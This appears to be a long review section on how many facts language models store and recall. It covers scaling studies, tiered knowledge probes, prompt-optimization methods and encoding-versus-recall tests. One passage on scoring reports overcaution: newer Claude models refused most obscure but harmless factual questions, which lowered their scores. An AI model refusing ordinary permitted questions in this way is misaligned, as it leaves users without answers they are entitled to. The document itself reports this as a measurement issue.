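In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured a model's capacity in facts instead of bits, as the largest number of facts it could learn with about 95% accuracy. The facts came from a table of real companies, with entries such as founding dates and legal representatives. Capacity grew in proportion to model size, and a line fitted to small models correctly predicted the capacity of one about eight times larger.

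Lu and colleagues used a similar line for Wikidata to estimate that memorising its 15 billion triples would take a trillion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) and 100 passes through the data. That is about 67 parameters per fact, or 133 bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate. Picking one answer from 100 million possible entities takes only 27 bits, so Lu and colleagues' models stored facts much less efficiently than that rate allows. The estimate also extends the line to a model thousands of times larger than any they trained.

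### Why real models recall far fewer

The estimate of 1.5 billion founding years assumes that the model is trained on each fact about a thousand times. With 100 exposures per fact, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 1 bit per parameter. Lu and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 passes over the data, their models could hardly memorise any set of facts to the required accuracy. Real pretraining usually goes through most text once, so a fact is repeated many times only if many documents state it.

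Other text in the training data can also reduce how many facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared in training no more than once. The models learned almost nothing about these people, but with 100 exposures to each fact in the original biographies, capacity for those facts still fell by a factor of 20. Even with 300 exposures, capacity was a third of what it was with 100 exposures and no extra text. Extra text that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

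At 1 bit per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model holds 7 billion bits. Dividing by 20 leaves 350 million bits, enough for about 39 million founding years. This is about a fortieth of the first estimate, and it applies to facts that appear 100 times in training, while many rare facts appear less often. The factor of 20 comes from one artificial mixture, so the calculation illustrates how quickly capacity can shrink but doesn't estimate how much a real model holds.

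Much of the loss may be avoidable. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold. They suggest that starting each training document with its website's name would have a similar effect, because a model could learn which sites contain facts worth storing.

A real model also has to learn grammar and reasoning, and it trains on an enormous amount of text. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has about 0.002 bits of storage per token. In their experiments on ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until their capacity ran out. With more text, they memorised less and learned general patterns instead.

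Models also use some of their capacity to store the same fact twice. Lu and colleagues trained models on facts in both directions, such as a company's representative and the representative's company. Storing both directions took about as much capacity as storing two unrelated facts, which fits the earlier finding that models often fail when a question is reversed. Related details of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, did share capacity.

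Finally, a model can use storage on a fact that it cannot recall. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not answer most questions after training on fixed biographies, even though these took up almost as much storage as varied ones.

### Seven levels of obscurity

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measures how recall grows with size in real models. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, and the harder ones come mainly from Wikidata and databases of computer science researchers. To get full credit on a question about a researcher, a model has to name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Correctly guessing the field alone earns half credit.

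Li sorted the questions into tiers by running six "landmark" models of increasing size. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and Li dropped questions that a larger landmark got wrong. The table's last column shows how many percentage points an open-weight model's score on each tier rises, on average, with a tenfold increase in size.

| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Example | Gain per tenfold size |
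|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Capital of Norway | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 8 |
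| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill | 2 |

Li then scored 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The score is the average share of correct answers across the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers. It follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.242 + 0.159 \log_{10} N$$

*N* is the number of parameters in billions. The formula predicts 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. Size accounts for 91% of the variation between models.

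A model's storage grows in proportion to its size, but a tenfold increase in size adds only 16 points because a larger share of the extra capacity goes to obscure facts, which this kind of test barely samples. Each more obscure tier contains many times as many facts as the one before, but the test has only 200 questions for each tier.

On tier 7, the best models score between 22% and 28%, and the typical model about 8%. Some of the correct answers are probably guesses. For example, a model could guess that Tadekho Hill is in Canada without having heard of it. Li also found nine tier-7 questions that more than a quarter of all models answered correctly and that belong in an easier tier.

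### How far to trust the scores

The tiers depend on which facts the landmark models happened to know. Li's rule implies that Qwen 2.5 7B missed the date of the Battle of Hastings, a well-known fact. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model almost the same size as the tier-3 landmark, got only 68% of the tier-3 questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro should score zero on tier 7 by construction, but it scored 11%, so some verdicts must have changed between the sorting and the scoring.

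The straight line also comes partly from how the landmarks are spaced. Those for tiers 1 to 5 span a 2,000-fold range of sizes, or 3.3 tenfold steps. If models gained tiers 2 to 5 over that range, their scores would rise by four sevenths, or about 17 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 16 points that Li measured. Different spacing would have given a different slope, so the slope doesn't measure how many more of the world's facts a larger model knows.

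But the design doesn't fully explain the line, since models from other developers fall on it too. Kandpal and colleagues also found a similar straight line for BLOOM on Natural Questions, whose questions weren't sorted by model size.

Li mainly uses the line in reverse, to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. These estimates have a 90% error band of about a factor of three in each direction. GPT-5.5, for example, is estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The same error is modest in terms of accuracy. A factor of 3.2 in size corresponds to 8 percentage points, so most models score within 8 points of what the line predicts for their size.

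The first version of the estimates was much less reliable. Li produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days with AI agents and without outside review. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This raised the scores of small models, which often lost points for wrong answers. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, many of whom share a name with another researcher. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion.

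Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The figures above come from the revised version, which drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 questions.

Refusals still lower the scores of cautious models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The share of tier 5 questions refused rose from 15% to 85% between the two. Claude Opus 4.8 likewise scored 12 points below Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt for questions about researchers probably makes this worse, because it tells the model to say when it doesn't know the person. Telling models to guess, as Epoch AI did, would make the comparison between model sizes cleaner.

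### Total size or active size?

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many parallel feed-forward parts, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains, a model's total parameters therefore differ from its active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token. Such a model can have a trillion parameters and still need fairly little compute to run.

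For recall, a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count matters more than its active parameter count, the number it uses for each token. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's test, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%. At equal total size, these models scored about 2 to 4 points higher than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

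Allen-Zhu and Li also found, in a controlled experiment, that parameters a model doesn't use for a given token still add to its capacity for facts. They replaced each feed-forward part of a GPT-2 model with 32 experts, so the model used about an eleventh of its parameters for each token. If only active parameters counted, capacity per parameter would have fallen about elevenfold. It fell by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures per fact, and by 1.5 after 100. A likely reason is that the router sends the same name to the same experts each time, so different experts can hold facts about different people.

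The same paper shows that attention layers can store facts too. Models with no feed-forward layers reached nearly 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, but with 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by more than a third.

### Have newer models of the same size improved?

On reasoning tests, small models have caught up quickly with older large ones. Under a trend known as the Densing Law, the number of parameters a model needs for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. If this trend held for rare facts, scores on Li's questions would rise by about 15 points a year for models of a fixed size.

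Li fitted the scores of 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to size and release date. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, a similar calculation gave a rise of about 2 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the first version of Li's analysis with several changes, including separate adjustments for each developer, and the trend stayed flat.

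Noise could still be hiding some improvement, since the upper end of Li's 95% confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or 4 points a year. At Li's slope, that would equal the gain from making the model almost twice as large every year.

Li explains the flat trend by saying that a founding year cannot be compressed, because it can't be inferred from anything else a model has learned. That is true of an individual fact, but current models seem to recall far less than the limit of 2 bits per parameter allows, so that limit probably doesn't constrain them. A bigger factor may be that developers have had little reason to train models on obscure facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with marked documents suggest that a model of the same size could store more, so the flat trend since 2023 may not continue.

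The trend also covers only open-weight models, so it can't show how much of the recent rise in the best SimpleQA Verified score came from larger models.

### Size and topic frequency in one formula

*Predictable Confabulations* considers topic frequency as well as model size. The researchers asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged in frequency from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly literature, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

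The program SourceVerify searched for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with the real record. A language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The quality score, from 0 to 1, is the product of these two results. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four checked it against human judgments. It matched them 94% of the time and never accepted a reference that a person had judged to be fake.

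The main analysis covers 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The formula is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives these scores for the rarest and most common topics:

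| Model size | 32 works | 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality, and size alone explains 42%. Within a single family of models, the figure rises to between 74% and 94%, but the data include only three models from some families. Models of the same size from different developers, or with different further training, differed in quality by up to 0.23.

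In this formula, a tenfold increase in parameters has the same effect as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works on the topic. But the number of works is a poor measure of how often training repeats a fact. Another thousand papers on climate change mostly add new references to remember, without repeating the old ones. So the formula doesn't imply that repetition hardly matters.

Li's questions show how much recall can vary between facts about the same entity. For entities with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47%. For obscure entities, these figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened. Founding years were especially hard to recall for towns, and easier for journals than the journals' fame would suggest.

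The researchers explain their formula with a signal-to-noise ratio. A network stores more concepts than it has separate dimensions, so their representations overlap, and recalling one also picks up interference from others. If the representations point in nearly random directions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions, so four times as many dimensions would halve the interference. On this account, a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal, which grows with the number of mentions, exceeds the interference, which shrinks as the model grows.

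This explanation fits the results, but others would too. For example, if training overwrites rare facts before their next mention, and does so less in larger models, recall should also improve with both size and frequency. The researchers present their explanation as motivation for the formula, not proof of it, and they didn't vary how often a fact appeared in training.

The citation counts of the real papers that the models listed are better evidence that larger models can recall more obscure papers. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Since the models chose which papers to list, these are probably the ones they knew best, and the test is weaker evidence of how well they know other papers.

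The smallest models' references were mostly a template with names filled in. Only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B were verifiable. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B cited an author named Smith on all 24 topics.

### Why scaling seemed not to help

In the formula, a tenfold increase in model size raises quality by roughly 1.48 × *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the current quality. That is 37 points when *q* is 0.5 but only 7 when it is 0.05. Quality on the rarest topic in the table rises 11 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters and 20 points between 70 and 405 billion, although the second increase in size is proportionally smaller.

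Li's tiers show the same pattern. Size helps little on tier 1, because almost every model already knows the answers, or on tier 7, because almost none does. Gains are largest on tiers 3 to 5, where many open models have intermediate scores. Gemma 4 31B scored 99% on each of the first two tiers, then 68%, 34%, 13%, 9% and 8% on tiers 3 to 7. Doubling its size should help most on the middle tiers. Its nearly equal scores on the last two tiers probably come mostly from guessing.

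This is the most likely explanation for the PopQA result. The comparison between GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters covered only a threefold increase, at sizes where models still recall few very obscure facts, so it doesn't show that larger models would also gain nothing. Running the same 4,000 questions on current models of widely different sizes would be a good check, but neither Li nor *Predictable Confabulations* did this.

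Larger models seem to do better even on entities that appear once in training, since OLMo 2's multiple-choice scores rose more with size on these entities than on frequent ones.

The quadrillion-parameter estimate for BLOOM has a related weakness. If accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, a straight line fitted near the bottom understates later gains and so overstates the size needed. *Predictable Confabulations* extrapolates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic, although its published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below a quadrillion, though they concern a different test, and they are at least 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study with a known parameter count. That model scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

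## How much does the prompt change what is recalled?

BERT-base's score on the T-REx part of LAMA rose from 31% in 2019 to 49% in 2021, with the same weights, because researchers found better prompts. Some of the additional correct answers came from facts stored in BERT, and others came from information in the prompts themselves.

A prompt can help a model recall a stored fact, or it can supply part of the answer. "Dante's place of birth was ___" asks for the same fact as "Dante was born in ___", but it may be closer to a sentence the model learned from. "Dante, the Florentine poet, was born in ___" reveals the answer. "Dante was born in the Tuscan city of ___" gives a hint, since even a model with no memory of Dante would have only a few cities to guess from. A higher score with a new prompt is evidence of more stored knowledge only if the prompt contains no such help. This is easy to check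 when a person wrote the prompt, but much harder when a program found it by search.

### Searching for better sentences

LAMA tested each relation with a single sentence, so it could miss facts that BERT had learned from different wording. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the software DirectX. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with Intel but "DirectX is created by ___" with Microsoft, the right answer.

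The researchers collected other wordings in two ways. One program found Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words that link the two. Another translated prompts into German and back to paraphrase them. The researchers then used a separate set of Wikidata facts, about 950 per relation, to find which prompts worked best. The table shows the percentage of LAMA's T-REx questions that BERT answered correctly.

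| Prompt | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's own sentence | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single prompt for each relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination of prompts | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Credit if any prompt gives the right answer | 52.6 | 56.1 |

Very small changes in wording could matter. Asking which position someone "plays at" instead of "plays in" raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points. For religion, replacing LAMA's more awkward "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to" raised accuracy by 60 points.

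The last row of the table overstates what BERT had stored, because a model that gets dozens of tries will sometimes be right by luck. If each of 40 prompts had an independent 5% chance of a lucky right answer, there would be an 87% chance of getting at least one. Prompts for the same fact tend to produce similar answers, so the real effect is much smaller, though not zero.

Part of the gain also came from common answers. When Jiang and colleagues counted every distinct answer equally, so that French no longer dominated the native-language questions, the weighted combination of prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy from 22.8% to 26.6%. This 3.8-point gain is less than half of the 8.5-point gain in the table.

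### Nonsense words and learned vectors

A prompt doesn't have to be a readable sentence. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) puts five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank, using the same tokens for every subject in a relation. The triggers start as placeholders. At each step, the program estimates which replacements for a trigger would most raise the probability of the right answers on a batch of training facts, then tries them and keeps the best one.

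The prompts the program found are mostly gibberish with a few relevant words. For the position someone plays on a team, it produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". BERT-base scored 43.3% with these prompts, about 12 points higher than with LAMA's sentences. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contained more factual knowledge than earlier estimates had suggested.

In 2021, Zhong and colleagues removed the requirement that prompts consist of real tokens. A model turns each token into a vector before processing it, and their method, OptiPrompt, trains the prompt's vectors directly while BERT's own weights stay fixed. The best version, which starts from the vectors of the words in LAMA's sentence, scored 48.6%. On LAMA-UHN, the version of LAMA without helpful names, it scored 38.4%, compared with 31.3% for AutoPrompt and 21.8% for LAMA's sentences.

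### What a prompt can learn from its training facts

These prompts learn from up to 1,000 facts per relation about subjects that don't appear in the test. A prompt can still learn which answers are common and which words in a name go with which answers, even though knowing Dante's birthplace doesn't help predict John Donne's.

Zhong and colleagues tested how much trained prompts contribute by training them on a copy of BERT with random weights. This copy stores no facts, so any correct answer must come from what the prompt learned in training. On a slightly reduced version of the test, OptiPrompt answered 19.9% of the questions correctly with the random model and 50.8% with pretrained BERT. Nearly all of the 19.9% came from giving the most common answer in the training facts.

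Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 wouldn't give the share of facts that BERT had stored. BERT may have stored some of the facts that the random model got right, and a prompt may exploit common answers better with a trained model than with a random one. AutoPrompt, for example, scored 0% with the random model, but with the real BERT it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test, although Shin and colleagues had barred proper nouns and the answers themselves from the triggers.

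A readable prompt can do the same thing by accident. BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time after "has the position of" and 50.9% of the time after "has the position of a". "Bishop" was the correct answer 27.3% of the time.

Splitting the questions into easy and hard, as described earlier, helps separate the two effects. The easy questions are those that simple guessing methods could answer after training on other facts.

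| Prompt | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's own sentence | 24.3% | 41.5% |
| Best mined or paraphrased sentence | 25.6% | 47.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points on the easy questions and only 2 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement probably came from better guessing. OptiPrompt's 9-point gain on the hard questions is better evidence that BERT had stored facts that LAMA's sentences failed to retrieve. It isn't conclusive, because a trained prompt might use patterns that the simple methods did not.

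The gain from OptiPrompt varied by relation. It did no better than LAMA on birthplaces (20.6% against 21.1%), where LAMA's prompt, "was born in", was already clear. For citizenship, LAMA used the ungrammatical "is ___ citizen", which fits answers such as "Danish" when the correct answer was the name of a country, and BERT scored 0%. With OptiPrompt it scored 47.1%, and 39.0% on the hard questions, so BERT had stored a lot of knowledge that the original prompt did not retrieve. For positions on a team, the score rose from 0.5% to 44.0% but was only 4.3% on the hard questions, which suggests that the optimized prompt mainly led BERT to predict the most common position.

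### The same question in different words

The searches looked for the best prompt, but users phrase questions in many ways. Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel to measure how much the phrasing matters. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___". The model had to choose from a list of the relation's possible answers, which is easier than filling the blank freely.

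BERT-large got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's wording, 65.7% with at least one wording, and 29.5% with all of them. So for more than half of the facts that BERT could produce, it failed with at least one wording.

ParaRel's main score, consistency, is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer, right or wrong. For example, if seven of nine wordings produce Florence, one Rome and one Ravenna, 21 of the 36 pairs agree and consistency is 58%. BERT-large scored 61.1%. It was more consistent on facts that it got right with at least one wording (65.2%) than on the others (48.1%), as we would expect if it had stored some facts and was guessing at the rest.

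Even punctuation affected BERT's recall. When Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, removed the full stop from the end of each prompt, English BERT's accuracy fell from 39% to 32%. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research, reports that BERT's accuracy also dropped sharply when prompts contained an irrelevant statement or a negation.

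Larger models are more consistent, but consistency improves slowly with size. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaned-up version of ParaRel on the first LLaMA models and on Atlas, a small model that searches Wikipedia before it answers.

| Model | Right with LAMA's wording | Pairs of wordings that agree | Right with every wording |
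|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 65B | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, with search | 80% | 74% | 42% |

A ninefold increase in size raised LLaMA's consistency by only 4 points. But the test itself probably causes some of the failures, since even Atlas, which had access to text about the subject, gave the right answer to every wording for only 42% of the facts. Some of the test's sentences are unnatural, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and all the models were less consistent on these. Some answer lists also include both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model that switches between them is marked inconsistent even though the two answers don't contradict each other.

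With more natural sentences, the average score hardly depends on the wording. Wiland and colleagues wrote three versions of each question for BEAR, and the score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 varied by only about 1 point between versions. But BERT-base's accuracy on one relation about capitals fell by roughly 80% when "has its governmental seat in" replaced "the capital of", while the Llama 2 models showed no drop. The researchers suggest that BERT had seen too few styles of writing because it trained mainly on Wikipedia.

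Average accuracy can stay the same across prompt wordings while individual answers change, because a new wording may correct as many answers as it makes wrong. Testing whether a model recalls a particular fact therefore takes several wordings, even when one is enough to measure accuracy on a whole benchmark.

### What solved examples add

Solved examples in the prompt might help a model by showing the format of the answer, such as a bare name instead of a sentence, by showing what kind of thing to name, or by supplying knowledge. In the earlier experiment with ten examples, BERT-large seemed to gain almost entirely from learning what kind of thing to name.

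Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found a similar effect inside a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. They tested ten relations in English and five other languages, using prompts like "The official religion in Thailand is", and decoded the model's state at the last token after each layer. In the middle layers, the top prediction was often the relation itself, "religion", which the answer "Buddhism" replaced in later layers. At layer 16, the relation was the top prediction for 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in the other languages. Adding five solved examples in the same language brought the figure for the other languages closer to the English one, and the right answer then appeared more often.

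They then tested whether the examples had to contain information about the question. They averaged the model's internal state over many five-example prompts, across all the relations and languages, and added this average to the model's state for prompts with no examples. Accuracy rose in every language, even though the same average was added for every question and so couldn't contain the religion of a particular country. The examples therefore seem to work largely by signalling that the task is to recall a fact.

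Five real examples worked better than the vector, presumably because they also show the language and the relation. They could also raise the score by revealing which answers are likely. If several examples about religion have the answer "Islam", a model can learn that Islam is a good guess, just as OptiPrompt's vectors learned the most common position on a team. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* lists the choice of examples among the main influences on measured recall. A fair test would therefore draw the examples at random and report how much the score varies between draws.

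### Writing the background first

A model can also write part of its own prompt. BART answered more questions correctly after it learned to write out the relevant passage first. A large model can do this without special training if the prompt asks it to, for example by requesting a paragraph about Dante and then his birthplace. Researchers call this recitation or generated knowledge.

The model receives no outside text, so a correct answer still comes from its weights. The paragraph probably helps because it makes the context more like the text the model learned from. It could also help the model work out an answer it hasn't stored, for example from the city where Dante held office.

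Having a model write background before it answers should help large models more than small ones, because the background is useful only if it is mostly right. If a small model starts by calling Dante a Roman poet, it becomes more likely to answer "Rome" to the question that follows. Misleading paragraphs from a search program caused davinci-003 to give wrong answers on PopQA, and a model's own mistakes could do the same. Thinking applies the same idea, except that the model writes the text without being specifically asked to.

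### Reaching a fact through a story

People often ask about a fact without naming the subject in the question itself. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) tested nine open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters on such questions. One might read: "Mirelo has landed in Uganda and is heading for its capital. Which city is Mirelo going to?" To answer, the model has to link Mirelo's destination to Uganda before recalling Kampala.

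The test used 1,742 facts in five languages. The researchers invented names for the characters and kept only those that did not appear in any of several large collections of text, so that the names would carry no associations.

Accuracy was generally lower on indirect questions than on direct ones. It fell most for native languages, capitals and headquarters, and hardly at all for continents, perhaps because there are so few to choose from. For manufacturers, accuracy was higher on the indirect question in English and Chinese. Larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but size made less difference for Qwen models.

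Replacing the invented names with common real ones made no consistent difference. In English, using names from five languages changed a model's accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. The models still got 74% to 80% of these indirect English questions right, so the story makes recall harder but doesn't prevent it.

Some of the drop may come from how answers were marked. Liu and colleagues counted an output as correct only if it began with the answer. After reading a story, a model may reply with a full sentence such as "Mirelo is going to Kampala", which would be marked wrong, although the three solved examples in each prompt should have made such replies less common.

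### Asking in another language

A model that answers a question in English can fail on the same question in another language. Fierro and Søgaard machine-translated ParaRel into 45 languages, and native speakers reviewed 11 of them. A multilingual BERT gave the same answer to both wordings of a question for 53% of pairs in English, but for only 43% on average over all the languages. XLM-R, a larger multilingual model, also averaged 43%.

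High consistency could also be misleading. In Japanese, the multilingual BERT was about as consistent as in English, partly because it gave the same common wrong answer to different wordings. When only correct answers counted, it scored 10% in Japanese and 28% in English. The translations may explain some of this gap, since the reviewers rejected 16% of the patterns they checked and corrected another 20%, but the scores changed little after the corrections.

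The experiments with Llama 3.2 3B may explain such gaps. When asked in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, the model got only 21.3% of the questions right. When it answered correctly, the English answer usually became the top prediction in the middle layers, around layer 21, and the answer in the question's language replaced it near the last layer. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model recalls the fact in a mostly English form and then translates it.

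The model can fail at either step. In 21.7% of the errors, it had formed the right English answer but didn't produce it in the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never ranked first. Most errors therefore happened in the recall step, and perfect translation would have raised accuracy only from 21% to about 38%.

The model was better at translation than these failures suggest, getting 56.1% of the answers right when asked directly to translate them. The researchers took the average difference between its internal states on translation prompts and on factual questions, and added this difference at layer 21. When the model had formed the right English answer, its final answer was then correct 68% of the time, up from 40%. Adding both this difference and the recall vector raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by 38 points in the weakest language.

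Telling the model to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back did worse than adding the vectors. Each of the three steps can go wrong, which is a serious drawback for a model that fails on 44% of single-word translations.

These results come from one small model and a few hundred facts per language, so the percentages probably don't carry over to larger models. But they show that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it when asked in Japanese. A test in one language can therefore underestimate what a multilingual model has stored.

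### How far to trust the best prompt

Rewording a clear English question now changes a model's average score very little. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in their 2026 test, which fits Llama 2's steady scores on BEAR. Prompts change scores more when they alter something other than the wording. For example, Epoch AI's instruction to guess can raise the score of a model that usually declines to answer, but it doesn't help the model recall anything new.

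Researchers often call a model's score with the best prompt a lower bound on what it has stored, because a right answer shows that the fact is stored, but a prompt can fail to elicit a stored fact. Even the best prompt for a relation can miss stored facts, because the wording that works best varies from fact to fact. BERT-base recalled 34.1% of facts with the best single sentence for each relation, but more than half with at least one sentence. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* also found that models store more facts than the best template reveals.

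The bound holds only if the right answers come from the model's memory. If a prompt makes BERT call everyone a bishop, BERT gets credit for facts it may never have stored, so its score could be above or below the true figure. Running the same prompt on a model with random weights, or on invented people, gives an idea of how much of the score comes from the prompt alone.

Calderon and colleagues deal with this by counting a fact as encoded after a single success and as not known after a single failure. By the first rule, a model that answers 40% of questions correctly with the best plain-language prompt has encoded at least 40% of the facts, apart from lucky guesses, and may have encoded many of the rest.

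## Is a failed fact missing or out of reach?

A better prompt sometimes draws out a fact that a model seemed to lack. When every prompt tried has failed, the model may never have stored the fact, or it may need a different prompt to recall it. More training text or a larger model could supply a missing fact, while a stored fact might only require further training to help the model use it, or letting the model reason before it answers.

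Calderon and colleagues call missing facts "empty shelves" and stored facts that a model can't reach "lost keys". Their 2026 study found that the strongest models had stored nearly all of its test facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking. This is good evidence that models often fail to reach Wikipedia facts they have stored, though the scoring rules probably overstate how often. Models may never have stored many far more obscure facts.

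### Ten questions about one bassist

The study's test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

| Questions | Example | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with the original text | The start of the band's Wikipedia page, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson" | Whether the model encodes the fact |
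| 2 direct | "Which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again?" | Whether the model knows the fact |
| 2 reverse | "Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again?" | Whether the model knows the fact |
| 4 multiple choice | The direct and reverse questions with four options each | Whether the model recognises the answer |

The passage in the first row is typically about 100 words long. In one version, the model continues the text. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the last sentence, because a chat model might continue the text sensibly without naming him. There are two direct questions and two reverse questions. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's phrasing and the other sounds more like something a user would type.

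A model passes a question if most of its gradable answers are right. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of the questions given with the passage, without thinking. It counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four direct and reverse questions.

These two conditions sort the facts into five profiles. In an encoding failure, the model neither encodes nor knows the fact. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking. In direct recall, it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking. In recall with thinking, it encodes the fact but needs thinking to know it. In inference without encoding, it can't produce the fact from the passage but gets it right with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

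### What the models had stored

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and graded about 4.5 million answers. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
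| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34%. Thinking cut these figures to 11% and 12%. The figures with thinking are slightly too low, because they count as recalled any facts that a model knew without thinking but got wrong with it.

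The Gemma 3 models are the best for comparing sizes because they come from one family. The share of facts they failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share they encoded but couldn't recall without thinking rose from 13% to 40%. The researchers conclude that scaling mainly helps models store more facts, and doesn't necessarily help them recall the facts they store.

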